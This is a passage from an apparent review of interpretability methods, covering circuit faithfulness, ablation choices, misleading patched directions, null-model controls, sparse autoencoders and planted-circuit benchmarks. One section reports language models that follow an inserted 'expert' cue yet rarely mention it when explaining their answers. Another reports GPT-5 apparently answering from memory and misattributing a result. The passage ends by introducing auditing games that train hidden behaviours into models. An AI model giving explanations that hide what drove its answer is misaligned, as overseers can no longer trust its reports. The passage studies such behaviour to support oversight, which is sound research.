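- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit's average logit difference was about 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance on this measure.

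A faithful circuit can still leave out redundant parts. The earlier lamp network with four neurons can run on A and B or on C and D, so a circuit with only A and B is perfectly faithful. But if K contains A and B, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full network still gives the right answers, so the circuit fails the completeness criterion. GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

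A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found small gaps. When they searched for the worst subsets by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. They acknowledge that the circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion. The circuit did better on minimality, because every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K, though some contributed little more.

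A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues would have had no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit if they had measured only faithfulness. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the two circuits did about equally badly when they searched for the subsets that gave the worst results.

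The 87% also depends on the MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons), which the circuit leaves out but Wang and colleagues kept running throughout. The model could still do the task if they removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but not if they removed all the later ones together. They did not explain what the MLP layers contribute.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to repeat the second name, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

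Researchers still use the task as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because success is easy to score and GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. The model's accuracy in that study was 79.7%, well below the 99.3% above, probably because the prompts or scoring differed. The circuit is now so well known that an AI agent that reports it after experimenting on GPT-2 small may have remembered the answer rather than found it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads, apparently from memory, and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

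### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two used the same one. They then repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit with small changes, using the same score, 100 × F(C)/F(M), for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
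| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The version with connections gives such a score, which is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions. Miller and colleagues think results like this would have made Wang and colleagues less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

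The last row of the table involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the score computed from the averages is 100%. But the scores on the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A prompt's score can be enormous when the full model's difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. So although the average is 87%, the circuit and the model behave quite differently on many prompts.

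Miller and colleagues found similar problems in other circuits. One study had examined how Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with averages, its accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy was 0%, because the other athlete always played a different sport and the new activations therefore supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one.

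Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to supply it to pass, whereas mean ablation leaves it in place and the circuit only has to choose the name. They saw the same effect in a tiny network whose program they knew in advance, where one connection belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. A faithfulness score is thus hard to interpret without knowing the method that produced it. This objection is stronger against Wang and colleagues' claim that 26 heads account for 87% of the behaviour than against their claims about the roles of individual heads, for which they had separate evidence.

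### When a patch activates a dormant pathway

A patch along a direction can produce the predicted output through a normally inactive neuron, as in the earlier three-neuron network. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism in two dimensions. Suppose a layer's activation is a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if Mary comes before John in the prompt and −1 if she comes after, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 for both orders, although changing it would affect later parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

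Let a = (1, 0) be the activation on one prompt and b = (−1, 0) the activation on the other. Patching from a into b along a direction v of length one gives

b + ((a − b)·v)v

This gives (1, 0) along the first axis, and the output stays the same because it doesn't depend on the first number. It gives (−1, 0) along the second axis, which is b again, because the prompts don't differ there. For the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference (a − b)·v is √2 and the result is (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it never takes in normal use, and the output can change exactly as if the names had switched places. This happens because the diagonal combines the first axis, along which the prompts differ, with the second, which affects the output.

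Large networks have many dimensions in which this can happen. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the table, a reduction of more than 100% means that after the patch the model on average gave the wrong name a higher score than the right one, as intended.

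| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output, and patching the entire layer did not reproduce the effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. This is perhaps their best evidence, since random weights cannot have learned anything about name order.

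In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check for a disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the earlier three-neuron network, the output is the first neuron plus twice the third, and everyone agrees that the first neuron carries the signal. But its direction also has a part that cannot affect the output, because raising the first neuron by 0.8 and lowering the third by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Without this part, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect.

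The objection depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and rescaling the remaining part to that length restores the patch's full effect. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes the discrepancy.) Rescaling also restores the misleading direction's full effect, so the check cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones here, although it did in GPT-2 small.

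Wu and colleagues also question whether there was much effect to explain. If a patch changes the probabilities of two names from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%, the logit difference halves but the model's answer stays the same. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably halves the logit difference is significant even if it cannot flip the answer alone.

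Both teams got similar results. Wu and colleagues obtained an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They also confirmed Wang and colleagues' claim that heads 8.6 and 8.10 matter more for name order than the other heads in their layer. But neither head worked alone, and the two together reached less than 20%, so the information seems more spread out than singling out these two heads would imply.

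The remaining disagreement is over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues say that these directions are facts about the network's geometry, and that a network can contain two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues agree that this is possible but doubt that it is common. They argue that nearly every MLP layer between two parts that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, and that it would be strange if all those layers took part in the task. The experiment with random weights supports their argument.

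The issue also affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when the disconnected part of each direction was removed. They showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method for editing facts by making small changes to the weights. This could explain why those edits had worked even in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return the other prompt's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues had done for the name task.

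### Why an unrestricted mapping proves nothing

DAS looks for directions, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated mappings between activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the mapping, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. Their proof requires five assumptions:

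- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each activation comes from only one input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore identify the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's intermediate variables itself, and, after a swap, select an activation that leads to the required output. The network then passes the interchange test even though the mapping performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

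The theorem shows that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. So Sutter and colleagues trained mappings for the indirect-object task, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and tested them on new examples. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B, then A" or "A and B, then B". The complicated mappings were small reversible neural networks.

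With an eight-layer mapping, the 410-million-parameter model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before training. The model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The mapping also worked on untrained models of every size and, to a lesser degree, on the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

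On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one candidate algorithm stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of mapping, probably because the mappings were still too small. The experiments therefore show that a perfect score isn't always evidence for an explanation, but not that a researcher can make any explanation pass at will.

Restricting the mapping restores some of the test's evidential value. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which amounts to looking for directions, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved as the model got better at the task. The strictest option is to use no mapping and swap individual neurons. Arora and colleagues took this approach in 2026 with their circuits for subject-verb agreement and state capitals, so no learned mapping could have supplied computation that the network lacked.

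Each restriction is also an assumption about how networks store information. If a network represents something in a form that is not a direction, a linear mapping will miss it, and the researcher may reject a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be. They compare the problem to an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from activations. A powerful probe could learn to compute the property itself. Researchers in that debate proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but did not agree on an answer. Restricting mappings to linear ones does not guarantee a correct explanation either, since the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layer was linear and had only one dimension.

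## Which results failed a control or lost to a simpler method?

Makelov et al. and Sutter et al. both got apparently good results from random weights, which could not have learned anything about the task. Random weights are an example of a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed structure should be absent.

A null model is necessary because a true observation may have nothing to do with what a network learned. For example, neuron A in the hallway lamp network becomes more active as more switches go up, but so does any neuron that adds its two inputs with positive weights. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative before training, a quarter of untrained neurons have two positive weights and behave the same way. A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and a null model estimates how likely the result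 is when the claim is false.

A baseline is a simpler method for the same task, used to check whether the more elaborate method adds anything. A method can pass a control but lose to a baseline, or the reverse.

Testing more components also produces more false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses in a dead salmon to photographs of people. The scanner recorded thousands of small volumes, and a few passed the threshold by chance. Similarly, testing all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL for a property that none of them represents would produce about 3,072 false discoveries on average at a 1% false-positive rate. A stricter threshold would help, and so would counting how many neurons pass in a null model. The interpretability paper argues more generally that researchers should treat an explanation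 as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

### Saliency maps on networks with random weights

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a category. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM makes a coarser map from the gradients at a late layer.

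In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image network, in 17 stages from the output back to the input. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately when the researchers took the signs of the values into account. The outline remains because the gradient is multiplied by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero and the map shows the digit whatever the network has learned.

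In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks do no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the images were partly responsible for such failures. If a picture contains a single object, the correct map for a trained network may highlight that object, and so may the map for an untrained one. They therefore built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined pictures from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one. The evidence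 consists largely of example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. But because Yona and Greenfeld had designed the task, they knew what a correct map should show.

The scoring has problems too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a common measure of similarity between two maps, which includes the factor

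(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero if C is small. A method that ignored the network and output random noise would therefore get an excellent score.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising only the later layers should leave some of the map unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can. This objection is weaker when all the layers are randomised, and guided backpropagation failed that test too. But it did better than plain gradients at finding regions where blurring changed the network's output.

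The replies show that a failure is hard to interpret unless the correct maps should differ, and that a pass is only weak evidence that a map is accurate. They do not justify explaining a network with a method that ignores it, and Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should do so. User studies test more directly whether the maps are useful. Leavitt and Morcos cite one in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which they helped only weakly.

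### Neuron meanings that changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meanings of neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences that activated it most within a collection.

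Neuron 221's top sentences followed different patterns in different text collections. In the Quora set, they asked about the meaning of songs, which made the neuron seem easy to interpret. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with dates, and in the novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

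Bolukbasi and colleagues also used two null models. The annotators sometimes saw the top sentences for a random direction, or ten random sentences. They didn't know whether they were seeing top sentences or random ones.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
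| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The neurons look meaningful when compared with random sentences, but no more meaningful than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the cluster differs between collections. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one reporting 23 patterns in 40 sets and another reporting 40 patterns in 25 sets.

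Some directions kept their meaning across collections. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. The researchers divided the activations into five groups, so the probability of a steady trend arising by chance in one collection is 2/5!, or 1 in 60. If the collections were independent, the probability for all four would be about 1 in 13 million.

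The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output for each sentence, not units inside its MLP layers, so the result does not transfer directly to claims about MLP neurons. The recommendation to test an interpretation on several datasets still applies to those claims. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote a particular next token, partly follows this recommendation. The top prompts for its neurons came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Two is a low minimum, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

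### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to describe by hand, so researchers often have a language model write the descriptions. Each description is then scored on how well it identifies the tokens on which its feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high average score means that the SAE has found something the model being studied learned.

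Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model. In two versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one of these kept the original embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input). The third version was the model before training. The fourth was a noise control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred. The team scored 100 features from each SAE.

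For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores across layers, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful units, such as uncommon words, are already rare in the input.

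A random network can pass this structure on. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of features of which few are active, D mixes them into fewer dimensions, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

This is the same list of features with a different mixing matrix and different noise. In experiments with small random networks, the layers seemed to make the structure more pronounced. Heap and colleagues did not determine how much each effect contributes in a transformer.

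The study's claim is only that average description scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more. An SAE might even be describing a random network correctly, if the network only preserves its input. The study also covers only one family of models and mostly uses one model to write descriptions.

Another measure did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and grows as its activation spreads over more. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if features become more abstract. It stayed low in random models because most features still corresponded to one or a few tokens. But entropy was consistently high in the noise control, so it is not enough on its own either.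 A convincing feature would need a good description as well as activation on varied tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Even if an SAE finds learned features, a researcher may be able to do the same job without it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes, small models that predict a property from activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete played basketball, and used activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

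Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a small set of meaningful features should make the right pattern easier to find. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression.

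With many SAEs to choose from, picking the one with the best test results could have made SAE probes look better by luck. To avoid this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who chooses a method for each task on validation data and then tests it on separate data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Enough balanced data | The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly |
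| Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAEs |
| Between 5% and 95% "yes" examples | No average gain from SAEs |
| Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over plain logistic regression |
| Test examples of a different kind, such as another language | SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression |

The last two rows compare single methods directly, because in those conditions the validation data would have misled the practitioner.

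An obvious advantage of an SAE probe is that people can read descriptions of its inputs. In a task to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected features responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance. On two of the three tasks they examined, keeping only the top feature improved performance on the altered test examples, by 0.024 and 0.052 in AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. But when they used SAEs to find misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets, simple methods produced similar results.

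Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. Plain probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than SAE probes did, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. Nanda co-authored both studies, so they are not fully independent.

The main defence of SAEs is that these comparisons test the wrong use. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of, while an SAE builds its dictionary without labels and could reveal a concept nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves list successes on other tasks. SAE features helped researchers remove a bias from a classifier, and ablating features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues add that each study examined a single example and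 that the baselines varied in quality.

The argument that SAEs help discover unexpected concepts is reasonable, but it needs a separate comparison with simpler ways of finding them, such as reading the examples a plain probe gets wrong. An SAE could also classify worse than a probe even if its features are real, because it discards some of the information in the activations.

### A control for the identity of a variable

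An untrained network is too crude a comparison for some claims. If a researcher says that a model uses one particular fact, the null model should match that model as closely as possible except for that fact. Eftekharizadeh proposed such a control in *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026) and tried it on the explanations that language models give for their own answers.

The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions, stating that an expert had concluded a certain wrong option was correct. With this cue, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models' internal computation still used the cue while they wrote the explanation.

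One test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the model's predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run whose cue named a different option moved them by 0.189. Nearly all the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option its cue named, so the effect is little evidence that the copied activations carried the cue.

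The main test used directions fitted to the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the variation between activations under different cues, on questions not used for fitting. Removing the relevant direction shifted the model's predictions 0.28% as far as changing the cue did. This was the largest effect in the study, and it was larger than the effect of a random direction with the typical geometry of the model's activations.

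Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which option each cue had named, and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. The general rule is

specificity = Δ(cue direction) − Δ(null direction)

where Δ is how far the intervention moves the predictions. The scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. At 70%, for example, only about 0.0008 of the original 0.0028 would be specific to the cue. Rules set before the final test required the null direction to reproduce less than half of the effect, with allowance for statistical uncertainty, so the claim failed.

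The two interventions must also change the network by similar amounts, and using directions of equal length does not ensure this. If an activation is (3, 1), removing its component along the first axis changes it by 3, while removing its component along the second changes it by only 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue direction and the scrambled direction caused changes of similar size. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test for one type of intervention, but in that case the cue direction caused a change about three times as large as the scrambled one did. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass and noted that this difference in size could explain it.

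Eftekharizadeh considers it impossible to hold everything fixed except the variable's identity, and the study does not claim to do so. Scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared. Changing the option named in the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so even a clean pass could not have separated these two facts. Eftekharizadeh therefore asks researchers to match what they can and report the rest, and treats a failure as "not established" rather than as proof that the model ignores the cue.

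This standard seems sound, but the evidence for the control is still thin. All the effects in the direction test were below 1% of the effect of changing the cue. The main experiments also did not test the scrambled direction where the model was already known to use the variable, so they don't show how often the control would reject a true claim.

### Which control would have caught each error

A weaker control would have missed the problem in each of these cases.

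| Mistaken inference | Control that exposes it | Weaker check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear saliency map shows what the network learned | Random weights, on images for which the correct maps should differ | Judging the map by eye |
| A neuron has the meaning suggested by its top sentences | Other text collections and random directions | Random sentences from the same collection |
| Well-described SAE features show learned computation | An SAE trained on a model with random weights | A model whose input is pure noise |
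| SAE features make better probes | The best plain method, chosen on validation data | Picking the best SAE on the test data |
| A direction that predicts a cue and affects the output shows use of that cue | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, with changes of similar size | A random direction with typical geometry |

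## Can interpretability methods find an answer that was planted in advance?

A control can show that a result would have turned up anyway, but not that an explanation is correct. To show that, researchers need ground truth, a correct answer about a network's internals that they know independently of the method under test. Ordinary training doesn't supply one, because nobody chooses the algorithm the network learns. Some researchers therefore build a network around an answer they chose and check whether a method or an auditor can recover it. The answer can be a circuit or a behaviour that the network conceals. Some interpretability contests use planted trojans or hidden labelling rules in the same way.

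### Compiling a program into a transformer

The cleanest way to plant a circuit is to compile it directly into a transformer's weights, without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that does this from a readable program. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One type of instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The other selects certain positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

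One of their examples calculates, at each point in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the program computes the following values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

Tracr traces the program's steps and lists every value that each step could produce. It replaces each step with a ready-made MLP or attention block, places each block after the ones it depends on, and writes out the weights. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x", and the next attention layer averages the marks to compute the fraction of "x"s. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, and exist only because transformers alternate between the two types. A method that gave either layer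 a role in the calculation would be wrong, even if it had a high faithfulness score.

But compiled networks look little like trained ones. Every variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues made two of their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, much like the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that parts of the network that were entirely zero stay zero after compression.

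### Training a network to contain a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues keep the known program but train a new network to follow it. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they apply the same interchange interventions to the program and the network, and penalise the network when the outputs differ. Training thus optimises the same agreement that researchers normally measure to test an explanation.

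Geiger and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2022, but parts of the network with no assigned step can still affect the output. Suppose a network should calculate 3x + 2, with all the work assigned to the first of its three parts. The parts actually compute 3x, x and −x, and the output is their sum plus 2, which is always right. If x is 1 and the first part's value is swapped for its value from a run with x = 2, the output is 6 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 8, as the program predicts. But swapping only the second part's value gives 3 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 6, when the output should have stayed at 5. Gupta and colleagues fix this by also swapping the parts that have no assigned step during training, and penalising any change in the output.

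InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. All but one follow Tracr programs, and the last follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main ones until every swap on the validation data had the intended effect. When they then tried mean ablation, only the parts in the planted circuit mattered, but under zero ablation some parts outside it did too. The results probably differ because parts outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, which zero ablation removes. The researchers acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

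Knowing the answer revealed a difference between methods that earlier tests had missed. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what parts of the network it can mask (p ≈ 0.0004). The two had performed about equally well in an earlier comparison based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand.

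The ranking may partly reflect how the circuits were planted, though. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training continued until every swap worked. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a June 2026 paper, uses InterpBench to test whether AI agents can describe what each part of a circuit does. Its benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 labelled parts. Because the tasks vary, an agent is less likely to answer from memory, as GPT-5 apparently did with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

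### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the benchmark *MIB* as a common standard for comparing methods. It mostly uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, whose true circuits nobody knows. Only one of its networks has a planted circuit, for the indirect-object task.

In the first of MIB's two tracks, a method ranks a network's connections by importance. Mueller and colleagues use the ranking to build circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure the faithfulness of each:

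f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. One of the track's scores, the circuit-model distance, is the area between f and 1 across all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. For the planted circuit, the score can instead be AUC, which measures how well the ranking separates the circuit's connections from the others. Random guessing averages an AUC of about 0.5.

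Most of the methods in the table use gradients to estimate the effect of patching a connection, which is much faster than patching every connection separately. "Integrated" versions average the gradients over several steps.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, steps in the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradients, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
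| Integrated gradients, steps in the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching has the best score of these methods on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted circuit, where it did worse than a random ranking. If this pattern held generally, a good faithfulness score would be poor evidence that a method had found the right connections, but the planted-circuit column comes from a single small network. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that exact patching did badly there because it takes so much computation that they had to use fewer examples. ACDC, which also intervenes on connections directly, did best on Gupta and colleagues' networks. Together, the two results support adding more planted circuits to the benchmark more than they support distrusting exact patching.

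MIB's second track tests whether a method can locate a variable inside a model. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one. If a method has correctly located the carry, replacing it with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search (DAS) generally did best, while SAE features did no better than single coordinates of the activations. For the variable that records a city's continent in Gemma 2, average accuracy was 75% for DAS, 66% for single coordinates and 64% for SAE features.

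No method located the carry variable well. The results for Gemma 2 were at chance, and the best average for Llama 3.1 was 54%. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the methods missed the variable, perhaps because it isn't stored as a direction, or whether the models add without using a carry. If the carry had been planted in the network, the same scores would have clearly shown that the methods failed.

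The newest MIB results come from a 2025 competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Several improved on the earlier gradient methods, for instance by averaging the scores of different methods or discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples. None of the eight has a score on the planted circuit. In the other track, one team used nonlinear mappings to raise the average accuracy for a city's continent in Llama 3.1 from 75% to 84%, but made no progress on the carry. Arad and colleagues caution that such a mapping may itself compute the variable, the problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. A planted network without the variable would be a good test of this.

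### Auditing games

An auditor of a language model usually wants to know what the model is disposed to do, and may not care which attention heads are responsible. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is.

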